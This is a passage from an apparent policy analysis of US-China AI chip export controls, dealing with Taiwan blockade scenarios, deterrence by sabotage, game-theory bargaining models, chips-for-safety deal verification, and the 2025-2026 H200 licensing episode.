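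The record otherwise neither confirms nor refutes Anthropic's theory. The United States has not yet built the lead Anthropic has in mind, and the progress of 2026 came while Chinese models were only months behind. Some game-theory models of a race give some reason for doubt, because in them a wider gap makes one side less willing to slow down.

Anthropic's plan to secure the lead before negotiating also has a timing problem. The company wants the lead in place by 2028, when it expects AI to transform the world. ChinAI's newsletter critique, *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, lists this two-year timetable first among seven assumptions it considers unfounded. If Anthropic is right about the timing, very little time would remain for negotiation once the lead was secure. After the 2023 agreement to hold talks, six months passed before the single day in Geneva, and another 28 months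 before the next session. If Anthropic is wrong, there is less need to secure the lead before negotiating.

The opposite view is that the controls themselves are the obstacle to cooperation on safety. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, argued in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* that American policy had blocked an international safety regime and would continue to, because no guardrails can work worldwide without China. He added that Amodei himself had warned in 2017 that a race between the two countries could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes". This view rests on the security dilemma, in which each country's defensive measures look like aggression to the other. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* complains that Amodei never discusses this dilemma.

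Triolo wrote in mid-2025, when there had been no official AI talks for a year. They have since resumed under controls that are tighter in some respects, so he was too pessimistic about talks, although a dialogue is far from the international regime he wanted. A defender of his view could reply that allowing H200 sales in December 2025 made the May summit possible, which fits the dates. But if Beijing didn't want the chips, the permission was a small favour, and it brought no commitment on safety.

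MacCarthy shares Triolo's dislike of the controls but not his prediction. On 13 November, he expected the AI dialogue to go ahead despite the coming tighter rules and the scandal over Nvidia's chief executive, which was then at its height. He was disagreeing with Thorbecke, who had written that the scandal was "extinguishing already faint hopes" for cooperation. The leaders did discuss AI in Shenzhen but produced almost nothing, so both were partly right.

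Several writers want the United States to make the first move. *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) argued that collaboration became the rational American response once DeepSeek had matched some of the best American models. Lifland would go further and pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, then negotiate hard for a joint slowdown. He would resume development only if Beijing seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as possible while trying to slow China down.

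A pause would be more convincing than a speech because American companies would lose money and time. Chinese state media could hardly present it as a plan to widen the American lead, as they did with Amodei's essay. But the United States would give up a large part of a lead that is only months long, and if China used the pause to catch up, American negotiators would be in a weaker position afterwards.

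In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Mowshowitz supports export controls but not the "aggressively adversarial framing" around them. Changing the framing would be easy, but whether it helped would depend on whether Beijing reacts mainly to what Americans say or to the missing chips. Guo complained about fearmongering and confrontation, while Xiang complained about chips and compute.

Both sides of the debate can cite Cold War precedents. In 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, the Soviet Union rejected an American plan to put nuclear technology under international control. The two countries first agreed to limit their long-range missiles in 1972, when their forces were roughly equal. Yet in 1963, with the United States well ahead in warheads, Moscow signed a ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments only months earlier,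 and that probably mattered more than the balance of forces.

### What else was on the table

Other disputes make it harder to judge the evidence for either theory. On the day of the Geneva talks, Biden sharply raised tariffs on Chinese electric cars, chips and other goods. Two months later, China suspended its separate talks with the United States on nuclear arms control, citing American arms sales to Taiwan. The dispute over Taiwan evidently damaged official contacts enough in 2024 that the lack of a second round can't be blamed on chips alone.

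In 2026 trade gave both governments strong reasons to get along. The September summit extended their tariff truce by two months, to 10 January 2027. *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026) reports that American officials were unhappy with Chinese purchases of farm goods and deliveries of rare earths, and that the two sides left those disputes and the issue of technology restrictions for the next round. An AI dialogue was easy to announce in the meantime. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Ng that the two sides might prefer to start with easier subjects such as farm trade because chips and AI were so contentious.

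Domestic politics also affected the timing. Trump's party had just lost the midterm elections, including in farming states, which made Chinese purchases of American crops more valuable to him. Xi was hosting the Asia-Pacific summit and wanted to show that he could manage relations with Washington. In Congress, the Nvidia scandal strengthened the case for tighter controls while the White House was preparing the AI talks. The American government was therefore signaling both tighter controls and talks to China, and neither came from a considered judgment about whether to show strength or restraint.

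Because the AI dialogue is part of the trade talks, it could also collapse for reasons unrelated to AI. The next few weeks will test it. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, Congress may pass the three chip measures in the defence bill at about the same time, and the trade truce expires in January. If the November rule and the new laws both stand and Chinese officials still help staff the incident channel, it will be hard to argue that controls rule out this kind of cooperation. If Beijing leaves the dialogue, the timing may show whether chips or tariffs were the reason, unless both disputes escalate in the same week.

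## Taiwan, sabotage and the risk of war

The United States and China could keep talking about AI and still go to war, most likely over Taiwan. China claims the island and has never ruled out taking it by force, and nearly all of the best AI chips come from factories there. Some critics of the chip controls think the controls make an attack on Taiwan more likely. Others worry that a government losing the AI race will attack its rival's data centres.

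### What a blockade would do to each side's compute

TSMC makes more than 90 per cent of the world's most advanced chips, Klingler-Vidra (2026) wrote in *How Taiwan came to dominate the global chip industry*. Stimson's *All-In on AI* gives a similar figure for the share of advanced logic chips (which do calculations rather than store data) made in factories in Taiwan itself. Nvidia, AMD and Google all depend on these factories. So does China, because most of its compute comes from foreign chips, practically all of which TSMC made.

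A blockade would stop new chips from leaving Taiwan but not affect the ones already running in data centres. China would probably lose its rented chips at once, because the United States and its allies would cut off access. By ChinaTalk's numbers, that loss alone would raise the rest of the world's compute advantage over China from about six times to about ten.

In a blockade of Taiwan, the United States would lose most of its supply of new chips. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's 2026 output has about 27 times the computing power of Huawei's. If a blockade removed 90 per cent of Nvidia's output, the ratio would fall to less than three.

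Even then, China would need years to catch up. If nobody outside China added any chips, and Chinese chipmakers produced as much every year as they have in total so far, they would need about 18 years to match the compute that everyone else already has. If their output started at that level and doubled every year, they would need a little over four. A blockade could therefore end the rapid growth of American AI, but it would work too slowly to stop a superintelligence that was only months away.

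### Whether chip dependence protects Taiwan

The German broadcaster DW reports that chips account for about a fifth of Taiwan's GDP. Taiwanese politicians and foreign analysts often call the industry the island's "silicon shield". The idea is that China would hurt itself by disrupting factories it relies on, and that the United States would have a strong reason to defend them.

Chip controls could weaken Taiwan's "silicon shield", because China loses less by disrupting production of Taiwan's best chips if it can't buy them. For this reason, Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, argued in 2025 that the United States should let Chinese companies buy chips from TSMC and restrict chipmaking machines instead.

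The logic is sound, but the effect is probably small. China still gets much of its compute from Taiwanese chips, and the controls don't cover most of the ordinary chips in its phones, cars and appliances. China would also lose far more than chips in a war. In January 2024 Bloomberg Economics estimated that a war over Taiwan would cut China's GDP by almost 17 per cent, or about $3 trillion, in the first year. Nvidia's sales to China in its 2025 financial year came to about $17 billion. Chips are worth more to their buyers than they cost, but even if these were worth ten times their price, losing them would add only about 6 per cent to that loss.

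China's aims in Taiwan are also much older than the AI industry. Its forces shelled islands held by Taiwan in 1954 and 1958, three decades before TSMC existed. China held one of its largest exercises around the island in August 2022, two months before the first chip controls. The big exercises between 2023 and 2025 mostly followed Taiwanese political events, such as the inauguration of a new president, and none closely followed a new chip rule. This suggests that chips are a minor influence on Beijing's decisions about Taiwan, though exercises are an imperfect guide to when a government would go to war.

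Selling China more chips could also help it win a war over Taiwan. The Chinese military could use them for drones, targeting and planning, and a stronger military makes an invasion more attractive. But armed forces need far fewer chips than a frontier lab does, so the controls probably can't keep chips from them entirely.

In the long run, China's dependence on Taiwan may shrink whatever Washington does, because Beijing wants to replace foreign chips anyway.

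### How the Arizona factories change the calculation

On 4 December 2026 TSMC broke ground on its fifth factory near Phoenix, Arizona. It also promised to invest $100 billion in the United States on top of an earlier $265 billion (Deutscher, 2026, *TSMC to invest $100B more in US chip infrastructure*). The site is due to have 12 factories, at least two of them for packaging, the step that joins several pieces of silicon into one processor.

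For now, TSMC's Arizona factories could replace only a small part of the chips a blockade would cut off. The industry analyst Handel Jones puts Arizona's output at about 30,000 wafers a month (SETN 2026, summarising a New York Times article). (A wafer is a disc of silicon on which a factory prints dozens of large chips.) TSMC's factories in Taiwan produce 250,000 to 300,000 advanced wafers a month. The Arizona chips are about two generations behind the newest Taiwanese ones, and TSMC still has to send them to Taiwan for packaging, so a blockade would stop them too unless another company could package them.

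The gap will narrow slowly. A second Arizona factory should open by the third quarter of 2027, but by then TSMC expects to be making chips in Taiwan that are again about two generations ahead. Taiwanese rules require the company's foreign factories to stay at least one generation behind. Stimson reports that the Trump administration wants domestic factories to meet 40 per cent of American demand for advanced chips by the end of Trump's term. Taiwan's economy minister, Kung Ming-hsin, said in July that the United States was unlikely to match TSMC's capacity on the island (Focus Taiwan, *U.S. unlikely to match TSMC's Taiwan production capacity*, 2026).

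If Beijing mainly wants to hold back American AI, the new factories give it a reason to hurry, because a blockade will do the most damage now, before Arizona can package its own chips. If it mainly wants Taiwan, it may do better to wait until the United States has less to lose by leaving the island undefended. Many Taiwanese worry that the new factories will make the United States less likely to defend them, and Stimson found that Washington's forceful approach to moving chip production had reduced their trust in the United States.

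### Whether Beijing would act before the chance closes

A country sometimes starts a war because it expects to be weaker later. Political scientists call this preventive war, and some fear that AI could cause one. In March 2025 FP Analytics, the research arm of Foreign Policy magazine, warned that Beijing might act against Taiwan, attack American interests or disrupt American AI work if it believed that American companies were nearing human-level AI. Bauschard, who relays the warning, adds that an overwhelming American lead could look to China like "a closing window". Triolo similarly wrote in The Cairo Review that such a belief could prompt action against Taiwan that Beijing "would not otherwise have considered".

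A rough formula shows how this argument fits with the one about the silicon shield. Attacking Taiwan makes sense for Beijing if

*V* + *q* × *r* × *L* > *C*

where *V* is what it expects to gain from an attack for reasons unrelated to AI, *q* is the chance that the United States will otherwise gain a decisive advantage, *r* is the share of that chance that an attack would remove, *L* is how much China would lose if it happened, and *C* is the cost of the war. Chip controls lower *C* slightly by reducing China's dependence on Taiwan. If they widen the American lead, they also raise *q*.

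With invented values of 40 for *V*, 200 for *L* and 100 for *C*, the left-hand side comes to the following.

| Beijing's estimate of *q* | An attack removes 10% of the chance | An attack removes 50% of the chance |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 44 | 60 |
| 90% | 58 | 130 |

Only the last of these is more than 100. Lowering the cost of war from 100 to 97, as a weaker silicon shield might, changes none of the results. For an attack on Taiwan to be worthwhile, Beijing would have to be nearly sure that an American breakthrough was coming and think that attacking would do a lot to prevent it. The second condition is hard to meet, because American data centres would keep running on the chips they already have.

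It is unknown whether China's leaders are anywhere near that sure. Rendall and colleagues think policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they see evidence of it, which makes preventive war less likely for now. They also find it hard to imagine a nuclear power going to war to stop another from doing something that looks harmless. They cite a RAND working paper by Burdette and Demelash, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which sets out the factors that make preventive war more or less likely and applies them to AI.

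But Rendall and colleagues also point to the Cuban missile crisis, when the United States risked nuclear war rather than accept a shift in the balance of power. They think a government would be most likely to take such a risk if it could see its rival's AI rapidly improving itself. That condition is closer to being met than it was, since Amodei and others now say publicly that AI is speeding up its own development.

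A RAND exercise gives some evidence that people become bolder when they believe AI can give a country a decisive advantage. In Predd, Chessen and Smith's *Infinite Potential* (2025), participants discussed how the US government should respond to a scenario involving human-level AI. Those who thought the first country to build it would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. The participants were advising Washington, so the exercise is weak evidence of how officials in Beijing would behave.

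### The oil embargo of 1941

Critics of the controls often compare them to the American oil embargo on Japan. In 1941 Japan had been at war in China for four years and bought about four-fifths of its oil from the United States. After Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina that July, President Roosevelt froze Japan's assets, and American officials then refused to release money for oil. Britain and the Dutch government in exile also cut off supplies. Japan had enough oil for about two years, and its admirals knew that an American shipbuilding programme would soon leave their fleet badly outnumbered. In December Japan attacked Pearl Harbor to keep the US Navy away while it seized the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies.

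Japan's position in 1941 resembles the current situation in some ways. Japan depended on one hostile supplier, expected to fall further behind and thought it had a better chance of winning a war then than it would have later. The political scientist Dale Copeland argues from cases like this one that dependence on trade keeps a country peaceful as long as it expects the trade to continue, but can push it towards war once it expects to be cut off.

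The differences are larger:

- Without oil, Japan's ships and aircraft would have stopped. China's forces don't need a steady supply of the newest AI chips to operate, and China makes some chips of its own.
- Japan could take oilfields and use them. If China captured TSMC's factories, it would still need Dutch and Japanese companies to service the machines and supply the materials.
- Japan faced an embargo on nearly everything and an American demand to withdraw from China. The chip controls cover a narrow set of goods, and Washington has not attached any territorial demand to them.
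- Neither Japan nor the United States had nuclear weapons in 1941.

The comparison also depends on picking a case that ended in war. From 1949 to 1994 the United States and its allies restricted sales of advanced technology, including computers, to the Soviet bloc through a committee called CoCom. The Soviet Union resented the restrictions and stole much of the technology, but it did not go to war over them. CoCom resembles the chip controls more closely than the oil embargo does, because it also withheld strategic technology from a nuclear-armed rival. China has so far responded to the chip controls by restricting its own exports of minerals.

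The events of 1941 are therefore weak evidence that chip controls will lead to war. They would be more relevant if Washington expanded the controls into a general embargo and Beijing believed it was about to fall permanently behind.

### Deterrence by sabotage

A government that feared an American superintelligence could attack the AI project itself, a more direct option than attacking Taiwan. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, think this threat could keep the peace. They call the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither side could launch a nuclear attack without being destroyed in return.

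They argue that one country's superintelligence project endangers all the others, because its owner may dominate them if it succeeds and everyone may suffer if it goes out of control. Other countries therefore have a strong reason to stop it, and they have the means, because AI projects depend on large data centres, power supplies and staff whom spies can recruit. They conclude that no country will make a bid for dominance, because each knows that its rivals would sabotage it.

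Hendrycks and colleagues describe how a country could escalate from espionage to covert sabotage, such as corrupting a training run. If that failed, it could launch open cyberattacks on cooling systems or power plants, and finally physical attacks on data centres. To limit escalation, Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to agree in advance on what each step means, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see enough to know that a project isn't a bid for dominance.

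Chip controls have a limited role in this plan, which relies on sabotage to restrain China. Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI chips to the uranium and plutonium used in nuclear weapons and want governments to know where the advanced ones are, mainly to keep them away from terrorists and rogue states. The plan also calls for the United States to make more of its own chips in case it loses access to Taiwan's.

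A large American lead in chips could undermine this kind of deterrence. A country with compute at many large sites can lose one and continue at the others, while a country with fewer chips is easier to stop. A wider compute gap would therefore make Washington worry less about China's threats and Beijing worry more about American ones. China would then have to threaten something more drastic to deter the United States as effectively.

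### Whether the threats would work

IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* breaks the argument into three claims: that China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence, that China would therefore be willing to sabotage the American project, and that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. If each claim had a 70 per cent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all three are true would be only about a third.

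China would also have to recognise the danger in advance. Satellites can find a data centre but can't show what is being trained there, and companies keep their best models private for months. As Rendall and colleagues note, AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, so two governments could honestly disagree about who is ahead. Espionage could provide some of the missing information. But if American labs became as secure as Parrack wants, China would know less about their progress and might assume the worst.

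The historical record on credibility is mixed. Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps studied attacks on nuclear programmes between 1941 and 2000, including attacks that governments considered but did not carry out. States were more likely to attack or consider attacking a country if it was highly autocratic, had a history of violent conflict with them or had very different foreign policy interests. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007.

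But all the nuclear programmes that states have bombed belonged to countries without nuclear weapons. The Kennedy and Johnson administrations considered attacking China's programme before its first nuclear test in 1964 and decided against it. The Soviet Union considered an attack in 1969, when China had only a few weapons, and also held back. These cases suggest that an open attack on American or Chinese data centres is unlikely, though neither the United States nor the Soviet Union thought China was about to gain a decisive advantage.

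Covert sabotage is more plausible, but it usually causes only a short delay. Stuxnet, a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed about a thousand Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2009, and Iran replaced them within months. An AI developer can keep copies of its model elsewhere and restart an interrupted training run. To cause a longer delay, a rival would have to attack repeatedly, with a growing risk of discovery and retaliation, or do enough damage the first time that the other side might treat it as an act of war. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, a 2025 essay by Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, gives similar reasons for scepticism.

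Deterrence by sabotage also differs from nuclear deterrence in its timing. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, so it can wait. In the version of deterrence by sabotage that Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) assess in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, rivals respond to a bid for AI dominance with preventive sabotage, which only works if it comes early enough. This gives them a reason to act quickly on uncertain information. Root (2026) found a similar problem in a series of game-theory models for RAND, published as *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*. Mutual sabotage was the dominant outcome, and the possibility of pre-emptive strikes reduced stability. Conditions for cooperation appeared when Root added shared risks, such as misuse and loss of control.

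Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that the impulse to sabotage would exist whether or not anyone endorsed it, because no superpower would let a rival turn an AI lead into permanent dominance. On this view, the choice is whether sabotage has agreed limits. That is a good reason to discuss limits and set up crisis communications, and the incident channel that the two governments agreed on in September 2026 could be a start. The argument gives less reason to expect sabotage to prevent a race, since a country might decide it could hide its project or absorb the damage.

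Other researchers would rather make sabotage and surprise attacks less useful. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurances to the other side and greater resilience. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes protecting the American AI industry against disruption and preparing defences against whatever a rival's AI makes possible, without trying to win the race or slow it. A country that expected to survive losing the race would have little reason to attack first.

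In Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a RAND and Perry World House collection, Kreps argues that developing advanced AI faster could make relations between the powers more stable, while Brundage warns that unrestrained competition invites disaster. For chip controls, this disagreement matters most while one side is clearly ahead but not yet safe from attack. A policy that widens the gap slowly could prolong that period and give Beijing longer to decide whether to act.

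## Chips as something to trade in an agreement

The United States could offer to narrow the gap with China, rather than widen it, in return for limits on dangerous AI work. People who treat the export controls as leverage think this is the best use for them. Withholding chips makes them scarce in China, which gives American negotiators something to offer.

An export restriction helps in a negotiation only if the other government wants it lifted. That government must also believe that the country imposing it will lift it as promised and restore it after a breach. The restricted goods must also stay valuable long enough for the two sides to reach a deal and see whether it works.

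Few goods meet all these conditions. Beijing probably wants memory and chipmaking machines most, because they would help China make its own chips. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that Chinese officials had asked for looser memory controls as part of a trade deal. But a chipmaking machine keeps working for years after delivery, so a later ban would not undo the sale. Finished chips suit a bargain better because they go out of date within a few years and the buyer has to keep buying, but Beijing has recently been rejecting them.

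### When sharing technology can prevent a race

In *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary 2022 paper, Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager worked out when two rivals would keep a bargain like this with nobody to enforce it. They named the paper after the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear power and checks that they aren't building bombs.

Two states start with different amounts of basic AI knowledge. In every round, each decides whether to do research, which lowers its payoff by 1 and may produce a discovery. Any discovery by the leading state could be the breakthrough that ends the race, and nobody knows in advance which one it will be. The winner then gains something in every later round, and the loser loses something. Research can also cause accidents that hurt both states. The states benefit from ordinary knowledge too. They split the benefit of what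 they both know, and the leader keeps all the benefit of what only it knows.

Under the bargain, the laggard stops doing research. Each time the leader discovers something new, it hands over one older piece of knowledge that it has tested, so the gap stays the same. If either state cheats, both return to racing permanently. The leader is certain to reach the breakthrough first, the laggard gets a growing stock of knowledge without doing the research, and there are fewer accidents because only one state is experimenting.

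In the paper's main example, a state that does research has a 40 per cent chance of a discovery each round, and one in ten discoveries at the frontier is the breakthrough. Winning is worth 1 a round and losing is worth minus 4. Each unit of knowledge is worth 0.9 a round. Accidents from each state's research do an average of 0.25 a round in damage to both sides. Each round counts for 5 per cent less than the one before. Solving the model with these numbers gives the values below. The leader's figures apply just after it has made a discovery, when it must decide whether to hand over an older one.

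| Gap | Laggard accepts the deal | Laggard races | Leader shares | Leader stops sharing | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.4 | 1.7 | 43.9 | 40.8 | Laggard races |
| 2 | −2.4 | −4.7 | 43.9 | 43.1 | Deal holds |
| 3 | −2.4 | −8.2 | 43.9 | 44.4 | Leader stops sharing |

The deal holds only at a gap of 2, which Stafford and Trager call the Goldilocks effect. At a gap of 1, the laggard has a good enough chance of overtaking the leader that it prefers to race. At a gap of 3, the leader has so little to fear from a race that it prefers to keep its knowledge to itself.

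High stakes make the deal possible. If the penalty for losing is 1 per round instead of 4, the laggard will accept the deal at any gap, but the leader no longer worries enough about losing to share anything.

Stafford and Trager also looked at deals in which the leader pays the laggard money. These often fail because the gap keeps growing while the laggard makes no progress. Eventually the leader can stop paying without risking a race, and the laggard, expecting this, refuses the deal at the start. Sharing technology works better in those cases because the laggard keeps the ability to start racing again.

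Instead of selling chips to China, AI Frontiers prefers renting them out in American data centres, where the provider can vet customers and block very large training runs. But a Chinese company that only rents has nothing left when the rental ends, much like a laggard that depends on cash payments. Beijing would therefore have good reason to insist on chips it can keep, and owning them would also make it easier for China to cheat.

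Stafford and Trager found cases in which the laggard keeps to the agreement even though the leader can't detect secret research, for example when the breakthrough is probably many rounds away. That example offers little reassurance to people who expect superintelligence within a few years.

The paper's historical example is the Non-Proliferation Treaty. By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that the treaty should simply ban the spread of nuclear weapons. Countries without the bomb objected, including several that American intelligence thought could build one within a decade, and the superpowers added promises to share peaceful nuclear technology. About 40 countries could now build nuclear weapons, but only nine have. However, some studies the paper cites found that countries receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to pursue weapons.

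The model fits the United States and China less well. It measures the gap between them in discoveries, and nobody can convert discoveries into months. It also lets the leader continue towards the breakthrough while the laggard accepts defeat. Egypt might agree to that, but a nuclear-armed power whose AI models are only months behind probably won't, so a realistic deal would have to bind American developers too.

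### What a chips-for-safety deal could contain

No government has negotiated such a deal, but enough proposals exist to sketch one:

- **Chips in instalments.** The United States would license a fixed number of older chips every few months. Neither side would then lose much from a single breach.
- **A register.** Belfield would give every advanced chip a unique identity number, record each change of owner, and send auditors to check a random sample.
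- **Training thresholds.** Developers in both countries would report any training run above an agreed size and assess its risks before starting. Belfield, writing in 2024, used 10^26 calculations and expected the figure to rise.
- **Inspections.** Inspectors would visit large data centres, including those that use Chinese chips.
- **An automatic return of restrictions.** Shipments would stop if inspectors found a breach or a government refused to let them in.

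An agreement could limit the number of chips in one place instead of limiting training directly, because inspectors can count chips much more easily than calculations. Large training runs use chips at roughly a third of their theoretical speed. At that rate, 10,000 H200s would take about eleven months to do 10^26 calculations, and 100,000 would take about one month. However, developers can get around a chip limit by splitting a training run between sites.

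Manufacturers could also build limits into the chips. One proposal is a chip that halts after a set number of calculations unless its owner gets a new licence code. This would give Washington some control over chips already sold, which it otherwise can't take back. But it would also let an American official switch off Chinese data centres, and Beijing is already wary of that. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 had hidden features for tracking it or shutting it down.

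### Which checks exist in 2026

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated 20 technical ways to monitor, verify or limit the use of AI chips and found that the ones a treaty would need most were the furthest from ready.

| Check | What it could show | State of the technology |
|---|---|---|
| Billing records and power meters | How much compute a known data centre uses | Companies already collect this |
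| Satellite images of heat | Where undeclared data centres might be | Works for large sites, but can't show what they compute |
| Software that recognises AI training | Whether a data centre is training a model | 95 per cent accurate when the operator cooperates; nobody has tested it properly against cheating |
| Location checks | Roughly where a chip is | Nvidia has software for newer chips, and customers can choose whether to install it |
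| A meter on the chip | How many calculations the chip has done | No working prototype |
| Cryptographic proof of training | Whether a developer trained a model as it declared | Among the least mature |

Location checks use the fact that no signal travels faster than light. If a chip answers a message from a trusted computer within 10 milliseconds, it can't be more than 1,500 kilometres away. Several such computers in different places can narrow the area. This would detect a chip that had moved from Malaysia to Beijing. In a deal with China, though, most of the chips would be in China legally, and the harder job would be finding out what they were being used for.

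Nvidia's H100 already counts its own calculations, but engineers designed those counters for debugging, and a government that controlled the chip could probably change the readings. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop a secure meter, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have one. If the companies started now, enough chips would have meters between 2032 and 2034, at least four years after the 2028 date by which Anthropic expects AI to transform the world.

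A deal signed soon would therefore have to depend on inspectors, registers and power meters. Ansari argues that this could be good enough, because a treaty only has to make tampering detectable, not impossible. Nuclear inspectors apply the same principle when they seal equipment and later check that the seals are intact.

Even perfect meters on American chips would not measure Chinese ones, which provide almost a third of China's compute. If only licensed chips carried limits, a Chinese lab could run its safest work on those and everything else on Huawei's. So inspectors would need access to whole data centres, and Washington would have to offer Beijing enough to make that access worth granting.

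### What the United States got for the H200

The US government has used chips in bargaining before, but not to get concessions on safety. When it allowed H20 sales again in July 2025, Commerce Secretary Lutnick said the decision was part of a deal over rare-earth magnets. Trump announced permission for H200 sales on 8 December 2025, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. The decision came a few weeks after his summit with Xi and followed months of lobbying by Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive.

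The Commerce Department set the terms in January 2026. Until then it had presumed that it would refuse a licence for any such chip, and now it would judge each application separately. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) applies to chips that score below 21,000 on its measure of processing performance, a limit well above the H200's score. An exporter has to certify that:

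- sales to China and Macau will not exceed half of the number sold for use in the United States;
- no American customer will wait longer because of the exports;
- an independent American laboratory will check the chips' performance before they leave;
- the buyer will screen its own customers and keep unauthorised users from reaching the chips remotely.

None of these conditions concerns how a Chinese developer trains or tests its models. Because the laboratory visit required the chips to pass through the United States on their way from Taiwan, the government could take its 25 per cent as an import duty, which Trump imposed on 14 January, according to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026). If customs officers valued the chips at their sale price, the duty on the $2.4 billion of licensed sales in Nvidia's latest quarter would be $600 million. Those sales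 were about 2 per cent of the $115.8 billion that Nvidia earned that quarter.

The United States received some money and some assurances about security and supply. Trump may also have wanted to protect the trade truce, but China made no public commitment on AI in return. The licences show that Washington can legally attach conditions to chip exports, and a future administration could add safety conditions in the same way.

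Beijing mostly discouraged purchases of Nvidia's H200. By mid-January David Sacks, the White House adviser who had argued for wide sales, was saying that China was "rejecting" the chip (Roy 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*). In July Chinese officials relented a little, and companies such as Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek could buy some chips, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in total, if they explained what they needed them for (The Straits Times 2026, *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says*). Analysts thought Beijing wanted to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" without giving up on self-sufficiency (Feng 2026, *Game-changer?*).

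Quaggin (2026) reported that month, in *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, had told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of H200 chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong. ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries under Chinese import licences in August but had to keep most of their allowance outside the mainland, according to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*.

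In early November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large-scale imports, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Those chips would have increased China's compute by about a fifth, based on ChinaTalk's estimate of the country's total. Several big Chinese internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each. Later that month Nvidia stopped its licensed shipments without giving a reason (AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026)).

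Chinese companies wanted the chips, but their government mostly refused to allow the purchases. An American negotiator who offered more H200s in return for inspections would have been offering chips that Beijing was already turning down when no inspections were required.

Beijing's position could change. It was able to refuse partly because Chinese labs had better chips from elsewhere. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on banned Blackwell chips, possibly in data centres abroad. If the November rule on rented chips works, legal chips will become more valuable to China. Strict enforcement and bargaining are therefore more compatible than the argument between their supporters suggests, because China has little reason to make concessions for licences to buy chips it can already smuggle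 or rent.

### Selling chips to keep China dependent

Nvidia and some White House advisers think the United States gains more leverage by selling chips to China than by withholding them. They argue that Chinese developers who build on American chips will find it hard to switch to others, and that Chinese chipmakers will lose the customers they need to improve. Huang told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country". Kessler defended the H200 rule on similar grounds in a Bureau of Industry and Security statement, saying that sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

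Sacks, like Sriram Krishnan, based his argument on market share. He warned that China would otherwise sell Huawei chips and DeepSeek models together across the developing world. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, compared the situation to the early days of 5G, when many countries bought Huawei's telecoms equipment because American companies had no comparable package.

A commentary in AI Frontiers argues that the comparison between AI chips and 5G fails. A country that buys Huawei's 5G equipment has to use Huawei's software, but an AI chip will run anyone's model, and Chinese developers have used American chips to train models that compete with American ones. The commentary also argues that Huawei is unlikely to export many chips while it can't meet demand at home.

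Still, Chinese developers depend on Nvidia's programming tools, which they have used for years to write their software. AI Frontiers itself notes that Huawei's tools are less mature and make training slower and more expensive. If China bought American chips for another five years, moving away from them would be harder in 2031 than it is today.

The United States can offer withheld chips as a reward for an agreement. Once China relies on American chips, Washington can also threaten to stop supplying replacements. But it can make that threat only after years of large sales, which strengthen Chinese labs, while withholding chips does not reduce the American lead in this way.

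Washington has also weakened the threat by reversing its decisions on the H800 and the H20. Jason Hsu of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, wrote in The Washington Times (2026) that Chinese companies had learned that American chips could disappear abruptly, so they would rather have a reliable supply than the best hardware. Lutnick made things worse in July 2025 by saying publicly that he wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology. The Financial Times later reported that the remark had insulted Chinese leaders and that regulators then discouraged companies from buying the H20.

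The events of 2026 count heavily against the dependence argument, which requires a buyer willing to become dependent. Beijing left a fifth of a national compute supply in warehouses to avoid dependence. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, gives the same explanation in Technopolis News, saying that Beijing would rather create demand for its own chip industry.

### Whether chips will keep their value

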